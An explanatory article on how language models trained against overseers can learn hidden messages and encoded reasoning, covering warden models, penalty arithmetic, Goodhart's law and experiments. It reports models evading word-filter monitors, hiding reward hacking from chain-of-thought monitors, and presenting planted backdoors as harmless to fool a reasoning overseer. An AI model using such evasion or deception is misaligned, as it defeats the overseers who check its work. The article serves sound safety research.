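# Steganographic collusion in language models optimised against an overseer

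## What are hidden messages between language models, and who is the overseer?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text, pictures or other carriers. Cryptography, by contrast, scrambles a message but does not hide that one is being sent. People have practised steganography since antiquity, with invisible ink and with love letters whose initials spelled out a second text. Since about 2023, AI safety researchers have studied whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, can hide messages in this way, and whether ordinary training might accidentally teach them to.

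Much of the supervision of language models consists of reading what they write. A model may write out its reasoning before it answers, or send written instructions to another model, and developers can check that text for problems. An *overseer* is any program, model or person that scores, filters or rewrites a model's text to stop unwanted content. It can be as simple as a list of forbidden words. A model might be rewarded for finishing a task and penalised whenever the overseer detects unwanted content. If that content helps with the task, the model may earn the most reward by keeping it in a form the overseer misses.

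### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories introduced the standard example of hidden messages in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can communicate only by letters, and the warden reads every one. He lets innocent letters through, but a letter in cipher would land both men in solitary confinement. So they have to write letters that the warden can read in full without noticing the message hidden for the other prisoner.

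In a later paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons restated his result in numbers. If each message carries *r* extra bits used only to prove who wrote it, the prisoners can use *l* of those bits for a hidden message without changing the visible letter. The letter is then easier to forge, because only *r* − *l* bits are left to prove authorship.

According to Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, a practical problem lay behind Simmons's prison story. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location. Each government had to work out whether the other's equipment could secretly send more information than the treaty allowed. This is closer to the case of language models than the prison is, because the suspected sender is a machine and people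 want its output, so they cannot simply switch the channel off.

In the modern version, the sender is the model that writes the text, and the *receiver* is the model that can decode what the text hides. The overseer, which papers on language models mostly call a monitor or an auditor, takes the warden's place. Anderson separates passive wardens, who read the mail and raise the alarm, from active wardens, who change it. A *detector* is a passive warden that reads a text and reports whether it seems to carry a hidden message. A *paraphraser* is an active warden that rewrites the text but keeps its meaning, which destroys what the wording may hide. Anderson's example of an active warden is an American postal censor in the Second World War who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased" and received the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

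As is usual in cryptography, Anderson's prisoners share a secret key, and the warden knows their method but not the key. Unlike the prisoners, two language models need not have agreed on anything. If they are copies of one model, they share all their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the network behaves, so any convention that training has put into one copy is also in the other. The models need not be plotting either. A training procedure that favours whatever scores well can produce a hidden code that no human or machine planned.

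### What one bit looks like

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In some sentences, "can" and "is able to", a pair that Anderson uses, work equally well. If the receiver knows that "can" means yes and "is able to" means no, the choice between them carries one bit, and the sentence looks ordinary to everyone else. Ten such choices carry ten bits, enough to pick out one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages. More generally, a free choice among *n* equally likely wordings carries log₂ *n* bits.

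The choice has to be free, though. Anderson warns that the sender must not change how often each form appears, or the warden will notice. If a writer normally uses "can" nine times out of ten and has to keep to that habit, each choice carries at most about 0.47 bits. *Covert capacity* is the number of hidden bits that a receiver can reliably recover from a given amount of text. It depends on how freely the wording can vary and on what the overseer does to the text before it reaches the receiver.

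### How a model could come to do this

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Researchers first got models to write one by asking for it in the prompt. Developers now train models to write long ones, because breaking a hard problem into written steps improves the answers. The overseer can also read this reasoning before the model acts.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model writes many attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, write the basic reward as

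r = r_task − p_CoT

where r_task is the score for a correct answer and p_CoT a penalty for forbidden strings in the chain of thought. Human writing contains next to no examples of reasoning hidden in this way, so a model that only imitated people would hardly pick it up. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, as Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, point out: a model that trains on its own output can acquire habits rare in human text if they pay, much as the Go program AlphaGo came to play better than the humans whose games it had learned from.

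In-context optimisation changes a model's behaviour through its prompt, without changing its weights. The prompt includes feedback on the model's last attempt, such as a score or an overseer's complaint, which the model uses to revise its next attempt. The revised behaviour normally disappears when the feedback is removed from the prompt.

How a model was trained affects how to interpret a negative result. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, note that reinforcement learning can reinforce a behaviour only after the model has produced it. A model that never learns to hide its reasoning through reinforcement learning may be incapable of it, or may never have produced the behaviour during training. They therefore also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on finished examples, so it doesn't have to discover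 the behaviour itself.

### Informing another model, informing oneself

Hidden messages can serve two different purposes. One is *collusion*, in which one agent secretly informs another. For example, an assistant that has seen a client's confidential accounts might write a market summary for a second assistant that trades, while an overseer checks that the summary contains nothing from the accounts. If the first assistant nevertheless uses its choice of phrases to tell the second whether to buy, the two are colluding, even if every sentence in the summary is true and harmless.

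In *encoded reasoning*, a single model is both sender and receiver. It hides intermediate steps in its chain of thought and uses them later. Roger and Greenblatt describe the model as choosing among words or phrasings that would suit the user equally well, then decoding those choices to reach its answer.

A colluding sender already has the information and only needs to encode it. A model that reasons in a hidden code has to read back its last hidden step, work out the next one and hide that too, all while writing text that makes sense on the surface. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, attributes the difficulty to having to compute and hide at once, within a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one word or piece of a word). Schulz and colleagues' main finding is that models learn to pass hidden messages far more readily than to reason in them. They offer much the same explanation,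 but call it a hypothesis that their experiments were not designed to test. Evidence of collusion is therefore weak evidence of encoded reasoning. Encoded reasoning is easier to start in one respect, because a single training run can teach a model to write the code and, in parallel, to respond to it, as Skaf and colleagues observe.

### Two conditions for hidden reasoning

Skaf and colleagues call a chain of thought steganographic when the overseer cannot detect the reasoning and the text is *load-bearing*, meaning the model uses its specific words to reach the answer.

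Whether a message is hidden always depends on the overseer. In Skaf and colleagues' experiments, the overseer was a simple program that searched for banned strings, and reasoning counted as hidden if none of those strings appeared. The models learned to replace the banned strings with other words or symbols. The researchers acknowledge in their definition that a more capable overseer might have followed these substitutions easily.

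Researchers test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Skaf and colleagues inserted fixed symbols into it and measured the accuracy of the model's answers. Schulz and colleagues corrupted one recorded value and checked whether the error carried into later steps, which would show that the model was using what it had written. They point out that an altered text is unlike anything the model would have written, so the test shows only whether the model follows the written steps or its internal computation when the two disagree.

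The load-bearing condition rules out two cases that look the same to a detector. One is the empty chain of thought. If training penalises the reasoning text and doesn't reward the outcome, the model can most easily avoid the penalty by writing nothing, or something irrelevant. Such a chain, which Skaf and colleagues call vacuous, hides nothing because the model doesn't use it to reach an answer.

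The other is reasoning inside the network. A model can do real computation in the forward passes it makes while writing, even if the words it writes are interchangeable or meaningless filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls this invisible reasoning and places it in the network's internal representations rather than in the statistical properties of the text. The distinction matters to an overseer because paraphrasing can scramble a code in the wording but can't disrupt a computation whose result was never in the wording.

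Schulz and colleagues chose one puzzle that a network can solve internally and another whose long versions it probably cannot. The first is to keep a running total that returns to zero whenever it reaches three. A transformer, the standard design for language models, can do this in parallel without writing anything down. The second is to follow a ball under five cups as someone shuffles them. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer of fixed size can track the ball internally for only a limited number of moves, and beyond that it has to write the ball's position into its output. The argument applies to long sequences and does not establish what a given model can do in ten moves. But it gives an overseer a reason to read the text, because a model has to write out part of any plan with enough dependent steps, and the overseer then has a chance of catching it.

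### A dispute over names

Not everyone accepts that Skaf and colleagues' models used steganography. Karpov reserves the word for covert writing in which "the act of hiding is itself hidden", and a text full of odd substitute symbols is visibly hiding something. He also excludes two kinds of evasion that others have called steganography. In dog-whistling, legible text conveys a sentiment that sways the decision without alarming the overseer. In gaslighting, the model offers plausible excuses after the fact, which contain no hidden information. Schulz and colleagues also require the text to seem to be about something else. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026), however, uses "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably.

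| Behaviour | Skaf and colleagues | Schulz and colleagues | Karpov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a known message in ordinary text for another model | steganographic communication | steganographic messaging | encoded messaging |
| Reasoning in substitute words or symbols that a given overseer misses | steganographic reasoning | encoded reasoning | ciphered reasoning |
| Reasoning about one subject in text that appears to concern another | steganographic reasoning | steganographic reasoning | steganographic reasoning |

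The disagreement is mostly about how capable an overseer to assume. Substitute symbols are hidden from a filter that checks for banned words, but probably not from an attentive human reader. A claim that models "can learn steganographic reasoning" therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of overseer was used.

### Security in the classical sense

Cryptographers use a much stricter definition, because they do not tie it to one particular warden. In the classical definition, a hidden message is secure if nobody without the key can tell the text that carries it from innocent text. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defined this statistically. In the perfect case, texts with hidden messages and texts without them follow the same probability distribution. Every detector is then useless, because its *false-alarm rate*, the share of innocent texts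 that it flags, equals the share of hidden messages that it catches.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, recast the definition as a game against a warden with limited computing time. The warden may first draw as many samples of innocent text as he likes. He then gets access to a second source, which is either the prisoners' encoder or a supply of innocent text of the same length, and he may even choose the messages for the encoder to hide. At the end he has to say which source it was. His advantage is

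| P(he says "encoder", when it is the encoder) − P(he says "encoder", when it is innocent text) |

A warden who says "encoder" 60% of the time when that is the correct answer and 55% of the time when it isn't has an advantage of 0.05. The method is secure if no warden working within the time limit can get an advantage above some very small threshold.

Hopper and colleagues proved that such methods exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography relies) exist. The text must also be unpredictable enough that every possible next passage has a probability below one half. In principle, this is a problem for an overseer who relies on reading alone. But the proof concerns methods that a cryptographer designs, with a shared key, and does not show whether training would ever find one. It also assumes that the sender can draw innocent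 samples at will. People are bad at this, and Hopper and colleagues warn that a real warden would exploit that weakness. In the journal version, they show that the ability to sample is necessary for security. A language model writes by sampling, so it meets this assumption more naturally than a human prisoner does.

The definition is hard to apply to a model's reasoning because it requires a sample of innocent text for comparison. A prison warden can collect years of ordinary letters. For chains of thought, Anwar and colleagues argue, collecting such a sample is circular, because one must already know which traces hide something. Ordinary reasoning also varies a good deal between models and between training methods, so a sample from one model may be a poor guide to another. A difference from an earlier version of the same model would not by itself indicate a code, because training changes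 a model's style for many innocent reasons.

In practice, researchers often judge whether a trace contains a hidden message by whether it looks strange to them or to another language model. Anwar and colleagues quote a very oddly worded passage of reasoning from OpenAI's model o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. Strangeness is an unreliable test because odd wording can be a leftover of training, and a good code would not look strange. Anwar and colleagues propose comparing two readers instead of comparing the text with innocent text. Their measure, the *steganographic gap*, is how much more a text helps the receiver with a chosen task than it helps a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the encoding.

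## Why can penalising detected messages leave the hidden channel open?

The reward formula in the last section describes a single attempt. Training raises the average over many attempts. If each flag from the overseer costs the model a fixed amount λ (lambda), that average is

J = average task reward − λ × P(flag)

where P(flag) is the chance that the overseer flags the text. λ is the price of a flag in units of task reward, so at λ = 0.5 two flags cancel out one correct answer. The formula has no term for hidden information. Hidden information changes J only through the task reward it helps to earn and the flags it attracts.

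Developers can set up such a penalty without thinking of it as oversight. Skaf and colleagues cite the commercial pressure to show users agreeable reasoning, and the example of DeepSeek, which has rewarded its models for coherent reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt mention steps that lead to the right answer but lose reward because they make the answer too long or don't match what the user expects.

A model can avoid the penalty by no longer using the unwanted information, which usually lowers its task reward. It can also work the information out inside the network without writing it down, but only if it is reasoning for itself, because a colluding sender has to put something in the text for the receiver to read. A third option is to keep writing the information down in a form that the overseer flags less often. The developer wants the model to stop using the information, but the formula rewards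 a drop in flags equally however the model achieves it.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant earns an average task reward of 0.9 when its hidden information reaches the receiver, and 0.6 when it sends none. It has two ways to encode the information. The overseer flags encoding A 90% of the time and encoding B 10% of the time. Its false-alarm rate, on innocent text, is 2%. (All these numbers are invented.)

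| What the assistant writes | Task reward | Flag rate | J at λ = 0 | J at λ = 0.5 | J at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding A | 0.9 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.45 | −2.70 |
| Encoding B | 0.9 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Innocent text | 0.6 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Without a penalty, A and B earn the same reward, so an assistant that happens to use A has no reason to change. A penalty of 0.5 gives it a reason to switch to B. The share of messages flagged then falls from 90% to 10%, but the receiver still gets all the information. A developer who watched only the flag rate would think the problem had shrunk to a ninth of its size.

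The obvious response is a larger penalty. Innocent text beats an encoding when

λ > (task reward gained from the information) / (flag rate of the encoding − false-alarm rate)

For A this is 0.3/0.88, or about 0.34, and for B it is 0.3/0.08, or 3.75. Any λ between those two values eliminates A but not B. An encoding that the overseer flagged 3% of the time would survive until λ reached 30. If the overseer flags an encoding no more often than innocent text, no λ is large enough, because raising the penalty reduces the expected reward for innocent text at least as much as for encoded text. This is true of every detector if the encoding is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense.

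If the assistant were reasoning for itself and could do the hidden step inside the network, it would earn 0.9 and be flagged only as often as an innocent message. At λ = 0.5, its reward after the penalty would be 0.89, higher than any in the table. Again, the penalty would not have stopped the hidden information from influencing the decision.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, a passage that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) begins with the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

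Here the measure is the flag rate, and the regularity is that texts with few flags tend to hide little. That may well hold before anyone penalises flags, since a model then gains nothing by avoiding what the overseer reacts to. Once flags are penalised, training also rewards texts that hide a message without being flagged, and for those texts the regularity fails.

*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind the law, and two of them fit simple overseers well. A list of banned words fails for a *causal* reason. The words accompany the unwanted reasoning but don't produce it, so a model can drop the words and keep the reasoning. A detector trained on known encodings is more likely to fail in the way called *extremal*: optimisation pushes the text into a region where the old correlation no longer holds. There is also an *adversarial* form, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*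 (2022) describes as active manipulation of the measure by the model. That paper judged its own models too weak for it. Encoding B requires nothing of the kind, because it only has to score higher than the alternatives. (The remaining mechanism, *regressional*, is the ordinary error of any imperfect measure, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that whether Goodhart's law holds depends on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed, and that it is more likely to hold when the gap has a long tail, meaning that the measure is occasionally very wrong. They call the law weak when further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. In the example, the penalty was useless if the developer wanted to stop the messages, but harmful if the developer wanted to know about them, because the overseer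 used to catch nine in ten and now catches one in ten.

Language models have shown the same pattern. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to hide their intent. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the effect in open models. Skaf and colleagues caution that in such cases the reasoning may have moved into the network's internal computation rather than being encoded in the text.

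### Conditions for the argument

Training will settle on encoding B only if the information helps with the task, the sender happens to try B, and the receiver learns to read it, none of which is guaranteed.

If the assistant does just as well without the information, the numerator in the threshold formula is zero, and any penalty eliminates an encoding that the overseer flags more often than innocent text. Reducing the gain from 0.3 to 0.01 would lower the threshold for B from 3.75 to 0.125. Roger and Greenblatt used similar reasoning in 2023, citing tests by Lanham and colleagues in which the exact phrasing of a chain of thought made no difference to the answers on maths and logic problems. If the phrasing wasn't helping, the models were probably not hiding anything in it. The tests are good evidence about those models on those problems, but they date from before developers trained models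 heavily on long chains of thought.

B may also never appear during training. If the assistant would write something like it once in a million attempts, and training lasts for 100,000 attempts, the chance that B appears at least once is about 10%. If it never appears, the choice is between A and innocent text, and at λ = 0.5 innocent text scores higher, at 0.59 to A's 0.45. The penalty has then worked as the developer hoped. But this result depends on the model and the length of training as much as on the overseer, so a developer can't assume that it carries over to the next model.

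B is much easier to reach if the model can get there in small steps. A text halfway between A and B that the overseer flagged half the time would earn 0.65, which is already more than A earns. Substitutes close in meaning to the original, like some that Skaf and colleagues' models learned, allow such steps. An encoding that works only when complete earns no partial reward, so trial and error is a poor way to find it.

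The last condition is that the receiver can read at least some of the messages in B. If it can't read any, the task reward stays at 0.6, and the sender's higher risk of a flag reduces its total to 0.55. Innocent text earns 0.59, so training would remove the encoding again. If the receiver understands a share *s* of the messages, and the rest have no effect, B earns 0.6 + 0.3*s* − 0.05. That exceeds 0.59 once *s* is above roughly 13%, and from there sender and receiver can improve together.

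A sender and receiver can move to a new code only if training changes both. If the receiver is a separate model with fixed weights, the sender can use only wordings to which the receiver already responds. A model that writes and reads its own reasoning avoids this limit, because training changes it as both sender and receiver, but it may still fail to learn a code. Roger and Greenblatt taught GPT-3.5-Turbo a simple code from 2,000 worked examples, so it didn't have to discover one, and two of six training runs still failed to produce a model that used the code accurately.

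### Three precedents

The example also assumes the overseer stays the same. A developer could keep training it so that it learned to catch B soon after B appeared. Researchers tried this kind of contest with small neural networks before language models wrote chains of thought.

Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, used three networks. Alice received a random message, usually of 16 bits, together with a secret key, and turned them into a list of numbers. Bob had the same key and tried to recover the message. Eve saw only the numbers. Training alternated between the two sides: Eve learned to reconstruct the message, while Alice and Bob learned to communicate and to keep Eve no better than chance, which means 8 wrong bits out of 16. (They didn't aim for 16 wrong bits, since Eve could then have flipped every bit and read the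 message perfectly.)

In one successful run, Alice and Bob, two networks that had not been given a method of encryption, first found a code that Eve gradually learned to read. They changed it after about 10,000 training steps, and by about 15,000 Eve was doing little better than guessing. Abadi and Andersen then froze Alice and Bob and trained new Eves from scratch. Six of the twenty runs had already failed in training. In the other fourteen, the original Eve had been getting more than 7.3 bits wrong, but the new Eves averaged 6.1 wrong. All fourteen codes were less safe than they had looked during training. Ten of the twenty runs still met the researchers' admittedly arbitrary standard, which required Eve to get at least 6 bits wrong while Bob made almost no errors.

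In a second version, Alice had only a public key, and only Bob had the secret key. The new Eves could often decrypt messages nearly as well as Bob. In one run, the encryption resisted five new Eves but failed after Alice and Bob trained further.

These results support the argument about the receiver, because they show that two networks that train together can develop a code against an opponent that keeps learning. But the conditions were much easier than those a language model would face. Alice and Bob shared a key, they could exchange fractional numbers that training could adjust by tiny amounts, and Alice's output didn't have to pass as an ordinary message. Abadi and Andersen left steganography for future work.

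Their results with fresh Eves suggest that an overseer's score in training is a poor guide to what information remains. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed this in a setting where no network was trained to communicate. They trained an encoder to turn a tweet into a vector (a list of numbers) from which a classifier could predict the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same vector, and the encoder was penalised when the adversary succeeded. A weight, also called λ, set the strength of this penalty. The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location.

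The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished vectors, using the same tweets:

| Main task and attribute | New classifier's accuracy, encoder trained without an adversary | New classifier's accuracy, encoder trained against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
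| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training had removed part of the information about race and rather little about gender or age, even though all of it seemed to be gone judging by the adversary's own score. For sentiment and race, raising λ from the default of 1 to 1.5, 2 or 3 left more information for the new classifier to find, and at 5 the encoder could no longer predict sentiment at all. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the main task failed to train.

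*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett et al., 2019), which Elazar co-authored, weakened part of this result. Barrett and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments, then applied the new classifiers to tweets by other authors and to blogs and reviews. Accuracy mostly dropped to near 50%. The classifiers had largely picked up accidental correlations in one sample, even for encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had reported 59.7% on tweets kept out of the adversarial training. The race result is therefore stronger, though it hasn't been tested in the same way across different sources of text.

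Later work also suggests that the choice of detector matters. In exploratory experiments on medical images, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that nonlinear classifiers could recover demographic information that linear ones had missed. Adversarial training may also be a weak tool for preventing such leaks. *BLIND* (2022) describes it as highly unstable and credits newer methods with handling the leak better.

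Elazar and Goldberg's encoder got no reward for preserving information about race, but some of it remained. They found that the tweets that still revealed race contained rarer words, perhaps because training had adjusted those words too seldom. A language model that benefits from hidden information has an incentive to preserve it, which makes the overseer's score in training even less trustworthy.

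Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a hidden channel that no one had penalised. CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image, in this case aerial photographs and street maps. One network turned a photograph into a map and another turned the map back into a photograph. Training rewarded realistic maps and photographs, and a final photograph that matched the original. The networks that judged realism were not trained to look for hidden data.

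The reconstructions were more accurate than the visible content of the maps should have allowed. A pattern of black dots on a white roof, for example, reappeared in the reconstructed photograph even though that area of the map looked plain grey. Maps normally omit such details, and many different photographs correspond to the same map, so the first network had stored the details in faint, fine-grained variations of colour. The second network had learned to decode these variations, and over the course of training it needed smaller and smaller ones to produce a given picture.

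Here the hidden information improved the training score, and the receiver trained alongside the sender. The demand for realistic maps had the same effect as a penalty, because it ruled out any form of the data that looked out of place. A developer can therefore get hidden messages without penalising messages at all, by rewarding a result that depends on information the visible format has no room for. Chu and colleagues proposed testing whether giving the map an additional channel, where the network could store the details openly, would remedy this.

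The code was also fragile. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, damaged the reconstruction almost as badly as much stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Training never disturbed the maps, so it put no pressure on the networks to learn a code that could survive disturbance.

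## What have experiments found when models are trained against an overseer?

Skaf and colleagues tested the argument by training small open language models with reinforcement learning on tasks where written reasoning helps. Their overseer, the string-matching program described earlier, penalised the words and symbols that would normally carry the information needed for the answer. No prompt in the main experiments asked the models to hide anything, so any encoding that appeared resulted from the reward.

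### Multiplication and coin flips

In the multiplication task, a model with three billion parameters had to calculate products such as 234 × 789 by breaking them into parts. The researchers first banned the asterisk, and the model wrote "times" instead. They then banned seven strings, including "times" and the everyday words "and" and "by", and the model switched to a different multiplication sign. Finally, they asked a language model for synonyms and banned about 70 of them. The model being trained then used a character that looks almost the same as an asterisk but that the program did not recognise.

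A person could easily read all three versions, so the result is better evidence about lists of banned words than about a model's ability to hide information. Skaf and colleagues conclude that models tend to use substitutes close in meaning to the original when these are available.

In the coin task, the model had no obvious synonyms to use. The prompt gives the coin's starting side and, for each flip, only whether the coin landed on the same side as before. The model has to name the final side. The overseer penalised "heads", "tails" and their abbreviations. In the successful run, the model replaced the two words with two letters unrelated to either word. Other runs during the project produced other pairs of letters.

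To test whether the model used the letters to keep track of the coin or did so internally, Skaf and colleagues wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves on 320 prompts. The model answered 98% of the prompts correctly both without a supplied opening and with one that contained only a label for the first flip. When they put the same code letter after the label on every prompt, accuracy fell to 56% with one letter and 55% with the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

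Those figures allow a rough estimate of how often the model relied on the letter. If a fixed letter matches the true state of the coin half the time, a model that ignored it would still score 98%, and a model that always built on it would score about 50%. A score of 55% or 56% therefore suggests that the model built on the letter in nearly nine prompts out of ten. The researchers also read the outputs and found that the model treated the letter as an earlier step in its own reasoning, which is good evidence that its answers depended on the text.

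They ran this test only on the coin task. By their definition, the multiplication result shows that the model evaded the overseer but does not show steganography. The partial products in a long multiplication probably matter more to the answer than the sign between them.

The coin result has its own weakness, since only one of the three final runs learned the code. The other two failed even though the researchers had tuned the training extensively to make the model try more varied outputs. Runs learned a code faster and more reliably when the prompt suggested one, or when the researchers mixed ready-made encoded solutions into the training data. The difficulty therefore seems to have been finding a code rather than using it, as in the case from the worked example where encoding B never turns up. Skaf and colleagues call their evidence on this point weak, but it suggests that current models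 have trouble finding a code unrelated to the original words without help.

### Names in stories

The third task used a model with seven billion parameters and computer-generated stories about who knows what, with questions such as whether one character thinks another has heard some news. The model earned reward for correct answers and lost reward whenever its reasoning included a character's name. Skaf and colleagues kept some names out of training to see what the model would do with names it had never lost reward for using. They trained the model ten times, each from a different random starting point.

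The model soon used fewer names, both penalised and new. Its answers got worse as the names almost disappeared, then recovered as it began to write substitutes. The substitutes appeared almost as quickly for the new names as for the penalised ones. They included nicknames, initials, changes of capitalisation and general nouns such as "person". In some traces the model used the name "Raz" for characters, which the researchers could not explain. The use of real names settled at an intermediate level.

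Skaf and colleagues take this as a general encoding scheme that the model can apply to names it has not seen. Writing initials works for any name, so the habit's spread is not very surprising. It still matters to developers, because penalising one set of strings changed how the model wrote others.

The story results are weaker evidence of a working code than the coin result. The researchers identified the substitutes by hand and did not test whether the model relied on them. Some of the published examples look more like confusion than encoding. In one, the model treats a name in the question as a typo and answers about a different character.

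Small details of the set-up also affected what the model learned. In early runs, the prompt asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model began to write characters' names in lower case too, which got them past the overseer. The researchers then removed the instruction. In other preliminary runs, where the reward was a plain sum of the task score and the penalty, the model produced random words that were not names and did not attempt the question. This is the vacuous chain of thought described in the first section, and it stopped only after the researchers combined the two scores differently.

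Their larger worry is that a model penalised for something trivial, such as swearing, might learn to hide its reasoning and then also hide it when reasoning about something dangerous. They did not test this. Their model applied what it had learned on some names to other names, which is a much narrower generalisation.

### Penalising thoughts about reward hacking

The OpenAI study on "bad thoughts" from the last section, by Baker and colleagues, was closer to what a developer might face in practice. It studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. An overseer that reads the chain of thought can catch this well, because models often write down what they are about to do. But when Baker and colleagues trained a model against such an overseer, the overseer became much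 less effective because the model learned not to mention the hacks, according to the summary in Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*.

This shows *obfuscation*, in which the reasoning about the hack disappears from view while the hack continues, but not steganography, because nobody has established that the remaining text carried the missing reasoning. There are at least three possible explanations: the model may have encoded its plan in other words, it may have planned internally, or the hack may have needed so little planning that the model could drop the incriminating sentences without doing worse at the hack. Anthropic favours something like the third and notes that the hacks in question were unlikely to benefit much from extra reasoning. Schulz and colleagues likewise point out that Baker and colleagues did not show that the model used the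 suppressed reasoning for any computation.

The coin experiment suggests that altering the innocent-looking text could help distinguish these explanations. If the change stopped the hack, the model would be relying on something in the text. Otherwise, the text would probably be a by-product.

Models seem less able to leave out reasoning steps that they need. According to Anthropic, Emmons and colleagues (2025) trained a model against an overseer until it stopped stating particular intermediate results in a maths question, and its performance fell. A developer can notice that drop, but gets no such sign from a model that hacks as often as before and no longer mentions it in its reasoning.

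Because of these results, the usual advice to developers is not to train models against overseers that read their reasoning, but developers sometimes do so by accident. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for several such accidents. It argues that they give people a misleading picture of current models, because a chain of thought cleaned up by training may make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. Later models trained on this reasoning could partly inherit the problem.

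### Collusion and learning from the prompt

In all these experiments, a single model reasons for its own use. The main result for two agents comes from Mathew and colleagues (2025). According to *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026), Mathew's team used both in-context reinforcement learning and the ordinary gradient-based kind, which changes the weights, to produce hidden communication that oversight and paraphrasing did not consistently prevent. This fits the earlier argument that collusion should be easier to learn than encoded reasoning.

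There is little other evidence on in-context optimisation. Schulz and colleagues tested frontier models with prompts that described a code and gave worked examples, but included no feedback from an overseer. Their tests therefore measure whether a model can follow a code, but not whether complaints from an overseer would lead it to invent one.

Eight models tried to hide ten values in the opening of an answer to an ordinary user's question. When the prompt supplied the values, several combinations of model and code hid them accurately and inconspicuously. When the models had to work out each value from the one before, almost no combination did. The models encoded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance, probably because they had worked out those few internally and only copied them into the text.

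### Persuasion instead of concealment

In 2025, Anthropic deliberately tried to produce hidden reasoning through training. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to solve programming-contest problems and plant a *backdoor* in each solution, a flaw that makes the program give a wrong answer on particular inputs. Reasoning helps with both tasks, and both involve thinking about the same code, so honest and dishonest reasoning are hard to separate.

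The overseers were copies of an older model, Sonnet 3.5, that estimated how likely the solution was to contain a backdoor. Anthropic set their thresholds so that they flagged 1% of honest solutions. It then trained three versions of Sonnet 3.7, each against a different overseer, and let them reason for 512 to more than 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It measured the share of correct solutions that contained a working backdoor the overseer missed. If this share grew with reasoning length, the model was getting some benefit from its reasoning without being caught.

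| Overseer in training | What it read | Effect of longer reasoning on undetected backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Output overseer | The code, without its comments | More with almost every doubling of length |
| Reasoning overseer | The reasoning and the code | A jump at first, then little change |
| Both, with a flag from either one enough | As above | No benefit |

When trained against the output overseer, the model had no reason to hide its thinking, and it discussed at length how to build a better backdoor. When trained against the reasoning overseer, it often wrote crude backdoors, with wrong answers written directly into the code for particular inputs, and the output overseer still caught them. But in its reasoning the model presented them as harmless, for instance as a way to handle edge cases, and the reasoning overseer accepted the explanation. This behaviour, which Anthropic calls persuasion,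 requires no secret code and resembles what Karpov calls gaslighting.

The combined overseer stopped this strategy from working, because the explanation could not sway the half that saw only the code. In a further run, Anthropic left the comments in the code, and the model went back to persuading the overseer, this time with misleading comments. When Anthropic removed the comments, the model's success against the combined overseer hardly changed during training.

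Several features of the experiment made the task easier for the model. The prompt described the evaluation and requested subtle backdoors. Before the reinforcement learning, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on reasoning that Anthropic had rewritten to sound innocent and checked against an overseer. The final test used the same overseers as the training, whereas a model that really planned to insert backdoors would have to get past overseers it had never encountered. The failure is therefore fairly good evidence that Sonnet 3.7 could not easily learn to reason usefully about backdoors without being noticed.

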